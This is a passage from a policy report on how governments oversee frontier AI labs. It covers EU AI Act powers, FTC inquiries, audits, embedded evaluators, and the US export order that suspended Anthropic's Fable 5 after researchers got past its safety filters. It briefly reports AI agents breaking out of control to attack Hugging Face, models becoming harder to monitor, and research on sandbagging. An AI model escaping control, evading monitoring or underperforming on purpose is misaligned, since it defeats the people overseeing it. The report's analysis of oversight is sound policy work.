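1. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, in which it asks questions before making formal demands.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents. According to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), a copy of the legal text, it can ask for the documentation that the Act makes developers keep, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
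3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, where the member states sit. It must either find the documents insufficient to judge compliance or want to investigate a systemic risk.
4. The Commission adopts a decision that tells the company what access to provide and by when.
5. Officials or independent experts carry out the evaluation.
6. If the Commission thinks the company broke the law, it sends preliminary findings, allows at least 21 days for a reply, and may then impose a fine.

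An investigation of systemic risk doesn't require suspicion that the company broke the law. A scientific panel of outside experts can prompt one by alerting the AI Office if a simple majority of the panel agrees. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

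The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on August 10, is much more specific. Access may include the model's weights, the servers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state during a conversation. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. This should let evaluators use the methods that worked best in the sandbagging experiment, methods that AISI could use only with a lab's consent.

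The Commission can require the company to stop logging what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the company could see the questions and prepare the model for them.

A company that refuses access, ignores a binding request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to the Act's usual maximum, which for the largest labs is 3% of worldwide turnover. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary grounds to think the company broke the law and the risk of serious damage is high enough.

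Neither article lets officials arrive at an office unannounced and search it, as the Commission can in competition cases. Officials can interview staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but they largely depend on the company to find the right documents and have to rely on the threat of a fine to make it do so.

### How the Commission has used its powers

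The first requests went out in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety. About twenty received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports.

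The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may have been confusing because elsewhere in the Act, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, though they can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes requests to model developers under Article 91 as legally binding, and dpa reports that these letters were.

The safety questions covered security, the use of outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. It then turned to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control, according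 to the European Commission.

On November 6 the AI Office sent both companies more questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but that it still lacked an overall picture. She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right, more letters may not help much, because a company can answer truthfully and still leave out incidents it didn't notice. Officials would need someone to search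 the logs for those incidents.

The Commission had not publicly taken that step by early December. It planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, say the rules don't cover the testing phase. The Commission replies that it can enforce them "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, in The New Indian Express, reports both positions.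 Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the break-ins show a failure to assess risk.

The second argument seems safer for the Commission when the company already sells a related model in Europe, because the duty to assess risk then clearly applies to that model. It would be weaker for a research model that the company never plans to sell. A court may have to decide, and until then a company has some reason to dispute a demand for records about internal tests.

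### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no AI regulator with similar powers, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from most companies. The FTC enforces competition and consumer protection law, and it has two main tools for getting information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. When it is investigating possible violations, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and sworn testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

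The FTC has used these powers on AI companies. In January 2024 it sent section 6(b) orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. Its staff published their findings almost a year later. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to seven companies about chatbots that act as companions.

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

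The FTC can demand records that California's emergency office can't, but it has to connect them to a law it enforces, mainly the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Investigators can ask whether a lab told the truth about its safeguards, or whether careless testing caused substantial injury to consumers. They can't fine a lab for failing to meet a safety standard that Congress hasn't enacted. But the ban on deception gives voluntary promises some legal weight. For example, a company risks a deception case if it falsely tells customers that outsiders audit its safeguards.

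The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four officials leading the president's Super Intelligence Force, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Ferguson could use what the FTC learns from the inquiry to write better policy, but a lab may wonder whether its answers will affect how the rest of the administration treats it.

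### What an auditor checks

A regulator usually investigates when it suspects something or wants to study an industry, while an external audit happens on a schedule. The auditor compares what a company does with a standard. In a compliance audit, that standard is the law or the company's own framework, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. An auditor who applied an outside standard could also conclude that the framework was too weak, but nobody has yet agreed on such a standard for frontier AI.

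Suppose a lab promises in its framework to test each new version of a model for dangerous capabilities before staff use it. The auditor would ask for a list of versions, pick some, and look for a dated test result for each. If the lab made 200 versions in a year and skipped the test on ten of them, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a 34% chance of missing all ten. Checking 60 would cut the chance to less than 3%.

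This works only if the list is complete. Staff make variants all the time, and an engineer may not think of a retrained copy as a new version. A careful auditor would therefore also check the computing cluster's records for runs of models that are not on the list. That requires much deeper access than reading a folder of test results.

Financial auditors distinguish between levels of assurance. "Limited assurance" means the auditor did some checks and noticed nothing wrong. "Reasonable assurance" means the auditor gathered enough evidence to say that the company's statement is right in all important respects. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale for AI with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, an audit examines a particular system over a limited time. At higher levels, auditors look at more of the company, get more access to confidential information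 and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The top two levels need methods that don't fully exist yet. A scale like this could stop a company from presenting a two-week review as a thorough investigation. But the level only indicates how hard the auditors looked, not whether the company's safeguards are good.

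The FTC's experience with Facebook shows how little a regulator can learn from a weak audit. A privacy settlement that became final in 2012 required Facebook to have an outside assessment of its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 and told the FTC that the controls were working effectively. During that period, in December 2015, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on a large number of its users.

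### Illinois, California and the White House

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Tam describes these as annual compliance audits, so they will probably do little about weak frameworks.

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, publish a redacted report and give the Attorney General the full report if asked. The state has since focused on AI auditors themselves, and in autumn 2026 it enacted laws that create a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring.

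California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General license private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The defence was meant to encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win compensation when a certifier made a mistake. The bill changed considerably in the legislature. The early version of AB 1405, another California bill, was more modest. It required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their names and accept reports of misconduct.

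Neither idea requires labs to undergo audits. A register can help a company or a state find an auditor and can make a bad one easier to remove, but it has little effect until another law creates demand for audits. Illinois's law will do that from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Congress hasn't passed, also includes independent evaluation.

The White House Accord of September 29 relies on promises. Six companies agreed to four layers of checks:

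- controls that monitor models in training and in use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from both.

The auditor's report therefore goes to the company's own directors. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the one-page text contains no promise to share the report with the government or the public. The directors can act on it faster than a regulator could, and an auditor may be franker with them. But if they do nothing, outsiders may never learn that the auditor objected.

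The Accord also leaves the standard to the companies, which promise to "meet regularly to establish standards". An agreement among competitors on minimum safeguards may help everyone, but it may also include only safeguards that all of them already have. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and say that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Legislation would deal with both problems better, because a public body could set the standard and protect companies that follow it. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn their commitments into law "over time".

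### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual auditor would probably have arrived at OpenAI long after the attack on Hugging Face. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a lab with continuing access to its models and staff, might have seen the June 27 alert when it came in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei included such evaluators in his three-step plan for pacing AI development, along with industry coordination and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for the other two steps. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

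OpenAI's own staff saw the June alert and misjudged it, and an outsider might have misjudged it too. But an outsider could be under less pressure from the company's deadlines and worry about different problems. METR's researchers, for example, spend much of their time thinking about agents that evade control, while an on-call engineer mostly wants to keep the system running.

Much depends on the terms. An evaluator who can read only what a manager forwards isn't very different from a consultant. These questions would help to tell the arrangements apart:

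- Who chooses the evaluators, and can the company dismiss them for an unwelcome finding?
- Can they look at internal logs, security alerts and unreleased models without asking each time?
- Whom can they warn if the company ignores them?
- Can they publish their conclusions, and who decides what to redact?

Neither company's pledge binds it as a statute would, and a company that lets evaluators in can still limit what they see or say. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, they could read the agents' messages and reasoning, but only for the week that OpenAI chose.

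SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only some of a lab's own employees, so evaluators working inside California labs might have less legal protection than the staff they work with. A confidentiality agreement could therefore prevent an evaluator with access to nearly everything in a lab from telling a government about it. Lawmakers could fix this without requiring labs to have embedded evaluators, by protecting anyone who has worked inside a lab and reports a serious danger to an authority.

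### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Governments have put their own people inside private companies for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site. They live nearby, can walk around the plant without an escort, and move on after a few years so they don't get too close to its staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones.

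Inspection worked well at the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska. NRC inspectors reviewed the plant's flood defences and found that the operator planned to stack sandbags about five feet high on top of floodgates whose top edge was roughly half an inch wide. The operator disputed the finding, but in October 2010 the NRC gave it the second most serious of its four ratings, and the operator strengthened the defences. When the Missouri River flooded and surrounded the plant in June 2011, the main buildings stayed dry. The old defences might have held as well, because the river didn't reach the height they were required to withstand, but the inspectors had found a real weakness less than two years before the flood.

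The OCC did much worse at JPMorgan Chase. In 2012 it had about 65 examiners on site while traders at the bank's London office made credit bets that lost at least $6.2 billion. A US Senate investigation found in 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio out of some of its regular reports to the OCC, and that examiners had not followed up when reports did not arrive or showed that the unit was exceeding its risk limits. The OCC learned how serious the problem was only after newspapers wrote about the trades in April 2012, much as Virkkunen's officials learned about some AI incidents.

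The NRC's inspectors could compare a specific plan with a known requirement, and their agency could force the operator to act. The OCC's examiners had to notice a risk in a unit that few of them were watching, using reports that the bank prepared. These differences mattered much more than the number of people each agency had on site. An evaluator at an AI lab would usually be closer to the position of the OCC's examiners, because AI agents can do a great deal in a few hours and there is no agreed way to measure when a model is becoming dangerous.

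Unlike reactors and banks, frontier developers also don't need a licence to operate. An embedded evaluator who finds a safety flaw can recommend a repair, but has no agency behind them that can shut the system down. In Europe, the AI Office could come closest to filling that role if it had enough staff. Pisonero Hernández reported before enforcement began that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, or about four for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions. The office was hiring 38 more people in July, but it would still be hard to put a resident team in every lab.

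### Secrets, security, expertise and independence

Developers have good reason to worry about their trade secrets. An evaluator who works for two labs could accidentally carry a training method from one to the other. The European rules bind experts to confidentiality and require the Commission to review their security arrangements before appointing them. Companies can also object if they think an expert isn't independent. These rules should be adequate for most documents, since auditors and tax officials routinely handle valuable secrets. Some technical ideas may be too easy to remember, though, and a waiting period before an evaluator works for a competitor would protect those better.

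Stolen weights would do more damage than a leaked document, so evaluators, like government testers, should normally work on the lab's own machines or at a secure site. The European power to switch off logging needs care. Logs let a company see what the evaluators are testing, but the company would also use them to discover that someone had stolen an evaluator's password. One solution would be to keep logging on and store the logs with a third party, which would open them only if something went wrong.

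People who can do this work are scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government does. Rules on independence make the shortage worse. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the past 12 months, and many of the best-known evaluators would have such contracts. These ties don't automatically exclude anyone, which is probably sensible while the field is so small. The Commission can also draw on its scientific panel or keep a standing list of experts, but neither will produce many more experts soon. Steady demand from laws like Illinois's might increase the supply, because people can then train for a job they expect to exist.

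Auditors' dependence on their clients is the best-documented problem with audits, and its remedy is also the best supported by evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat with 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported that only 7% of the factories broke the limit for particles in the air. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

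The researchers changed the auditors' incentives at about half the factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

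A state could copy most of the design for AI labs, although a second team can't repeat a judgement about a safety framework as easily as a measurement of a factory's dust emissions. Developers would pay into a fund, as nuclear operators and banks already pay for their supervisors. A public body would assign the auditors and have a second team recheck part of their work. Random assignment would be difficult with only three or four qualified firms, some of which might have worked for the lab before. The public body could still choose among them, so an auditor wouldn't need to please the lab to get next year's contract.

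## Government orders to restrict or withdraw a model

An outside evaluator who finds a serious danger in a model can warn the company and perhaps a regulator, but only someone with legal authority can order the company to stop. In the EU, the AI Act gives that authority to the European Commission. The United States has no statute written for this purpose, so the Commerce Department used an export law when it wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. American officials can also ask a court for an injunction, as California's Attorney General has done in his suit against OpenAI. They must then convince a judge that the company broke an existing law, which can take months.

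### Export controls and "is informed" letters

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Usually, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a rule that applies to every exporter. The department can act more quickly by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a specified export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, and it does not make them public.

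The "deemed export" rule treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to releases to lawful permanent residents.

These letters require little procedure. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. The 2018 Act also exempts most of Commerce's export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a company has good reason to comply with a letter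 before challenging it.

### The Fable 5 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners to help them defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

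Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about the flaw. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then spoke to Dario Amodei by phone. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and Anthropic refused. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

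The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night but kept its older models running.

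Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A credit card or IP address may show where a customer is, but not whether they are a citizen or permanent resident. Many users also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they might have to control indirect access by foreign staff, for example through a coding tool that automatically sends requests to Fable.

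The order lasted 18 days, from June 12 to its withdrawal on June 30, and news stories often give this as the length of the suspension. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after disabling it and 22 days after its launch. Some Mythos 5 users regained access earlier. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

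### The evidence and the settlement

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, but did not describe the facts behind it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had, however, seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

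Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon report in more detail. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The June 12 statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. But Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

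The two sides may partly have been arguing about different things. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure doesn't expose anything dangerous. It says the Amazon technique got past the filters only within this "safety margin". An official could accept that the results were ordinary and still worry that the same weakness might let an attacker go further. That would be a reason to test the weakness further, but Commerce does not appear to have published any such tests.

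Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said Commerce's testing centre, then called CAISI, was responsible for assessment. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested both its old and new filters and agreed that the filters were "extraordinarily strong". It doesn't say whether the researchers reached that view before the order or during the negotiations. The centre's reports would settle the question, but they aren't public.

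Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on June 15 and kept working with the government for the next two weeks. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also interrupts ordinary programming and debugging more often. In return for the government withdrawing the controls, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer that sued over the order, describes these terms in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

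The promises probably matter more than the filter. If Anthropic's tests are right, the filter blocks something attackers could already do with older models. But the promises give the government a continuing role in the company's releases, and Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane reads the June 30 letter as containing no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to more partners in the United States and abroad.

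### Was the order legal?

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate it, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The main legal dispute is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. When a user in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only an answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its supporters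 thought Commerce didn't already have that power.

The government also has an argument, since export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, as Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He suggested that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build or use a cyber weapon. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. It also considers whether access might count as an export because a foreign lab could train a copy on the model's answers. The essay doubts this because the export rules don't treat the release of a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export,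 even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

The two provisions Lutnick chose caused further problems. The first covers military intelligence users in specified countries, but he applied it to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign staff in California. The second lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that goes with that power (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)). They also asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the order, and asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities. Kessler later said no interagency review was necessary.

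Harvard Law Review calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", which seems fair. The order would have been easier to defend if it had covered only the weights, or only users linked to Chinese or Russian intelligence. But controls on the weights alone wouldn't have applied to ordinary customers, and Anthropic can't easily tell which of its users work for a foreign spy agency.

### The European power to withdraw a model

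Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission an explicit power to act against a general-purpose model. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can request that a developer:

- comply with its duties under the Act;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

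The Commission needs a prior evaluation only for a request to reduce a risk. A request to withdraw a model still has to be proportionate, so the Commission would need to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. It normally has to give reasons and let the company respond, though it can hear the company later if the matter is too urgent to wait. The company can then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision.

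The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This resembles what happened between Commerce and Anthropic, except that the Commission must issue a formal decision, which a court can review.

The Commission can enforce a "request" under Article 93 because Article 101 lets it fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores one. For a lab with €50 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is 3% of that, or €1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

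The Commission had not publicly used either article by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power to enforce them.

### Bills in Congress

Two of the four House members who questioned Lutnick have introduced bills that would give the government clearer powers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents, and the bill proposes graduated responses (Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026)).

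Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt or limit AI development at a company whose conduct creates an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because this power covers development as well as release, it could apply to a model that only the lab's own staff use.

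Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the company decide whether to use it. That would help if a company noticed it was losing control of a system, but not if it disagreed with the government about the danger. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Limiting the bill to models above a compute threshold would answer most of Paul's objection.

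Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and announced a bill to ban "superintelligence" permanently. None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

### Speed, evidence, appeal and reach

The Anthropic letter and the European power let a company release a model without prior approval and keep offering it until an official objects, whereas a licensing law requires an official's approval before release.

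| | Ad hoc order (the Anthropic letter) | Regulator's power (Article 93) | Licence before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Probably weeks or months, but faster in an emergency | The model stays off the market until officials decide |
| Evidence | Officials decide that the risk is unacceptable and may keep their reasons vague | Officials must give reasons that a court can examine | The developer must show that the model meets the standard |
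| Right of appeal | Narrow | EU courts can annul the decision and review any fine | Whatever the statute provides, usually a challenge to a refusal |
| Reach over internal deployment | Foreign employees only | Weak for a model that the company never offers in Europe | None, unless the licence also covers training or internal use |

Under the letter, Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept using both models internally, even to develop the next ones, but a British engineer in the same office could not. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

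A power that covers only released products also wouldn't have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later paused some of its training without a government order. To stop a similar test in progress, an official would need a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act and a timely incident report.

All three designs need some agreement about how much danger is too much. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that would score jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Such a scale would have given Commerce and Anthropic something specific to disagree about in June. But a government shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by the companies it will judge.

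### Should frontier models need a licence?

In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate committee a licensing agency for the most capable AI. The argument for licensing is strongest for open models, because neither an export letter nor a European recall can retrieve copies people have already downloaded. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows much more about the model than officials do.

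Drug regulation shows how useful it can be to let a regulator keep a product off the market without proving that it is dangerous. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. While the application was pending, doctors discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, mostly in Europe.

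Drug reviewers can rely on trials that give a drug to some patients and not others and compare the results, but AI evaluators have no equally good experiment for testing whether a model will help a terrorist or escape control. A licensing agency might refuse nearly every model because no developer can prove that its model is safe, or approve nearly every model after routine tests. Anthropic made a similar point in June, saying that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

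Critics of licensing also worry that it would entrench the largest companies. Suppose the application fee is $20 million and approval takes three months. The fee would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, but 10% for one that earns $200 million, and the smaller lab may have no other product to sell while it waits. A government could charge fees in proportion to revenue and require licences only for models near the frontier. This would spare smaller labs most of the cost, but large labs would still have more staff to deal with the agency and more influence over its tests.

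Delay is a more serious problem. The FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly in July 2026 and began rolling out its successor in September, so an agency working at the FDA's pace would still have been reviewing one model when the next was ready. Delay can also reduce safety. While Mythos 5 was unavailable, network defenders could not use it to find vulnerabilities, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss also hurt allies' cyber capabilities. A short deadline would limit these harms but give evaluators less time to find problems.

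The Fable case makes political misuse of such orders easy to imagine. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme national-security policy (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic had spent months warning how dangerous Mythos was, and officials believed it.

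Supporters of licensing can reply that the president already has this power, without the limits a statute could set. Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that don't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409, and that the companies now know about these tools. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

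The reply is good but incomplete, because a licensing law could also give a hostile president more opportunities to hurt a company. Lutnick had to sign a letter and defend it, and within a week members of both parties were asking for his reasons. Under a licensing law, an official could hurt a company simply by not acting on its application. Automatic approval after a deadline, which De Mooy wants for the current framework, would prevent that. Congress would have to repeal or narrow the export power at the same time, or an official who missed the deadline could send the company an "is informed" letter the next day.

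## Governments as customers, suppliers and owners

Besides using export orders and licences to forbid certain actions, a government can influence a lab by buying its models, lending it resources or owning part of it. In principle, a lab that dislikes the terms can turn the money down. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, has tested how free labs are to refuse.

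### What a customer can ask for

A government customer gives a lab revenue and access to classified work, and the contract sets out how the government may use the model. Before any contract is signed, eligibility rules determine who can sell to the government. For example, Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Contracts must make the company pay for removing a model that breaks these terms. A purchasing rule may also change the models everyone else uses, because training a separate version for the government costs money.

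A company needs a security clearance to do classified work. To get one, it has to disclose foreign ownership and have its senior managers vetted. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the best public record of how a lab and a military work together.

Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, models Anthropic made for national security users. Its usage policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. A filter scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. In July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

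The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, so the government learns a good deal about the version it is buying. It learns much less this way about the lab's unreleased research models or what the lab's staff do with them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

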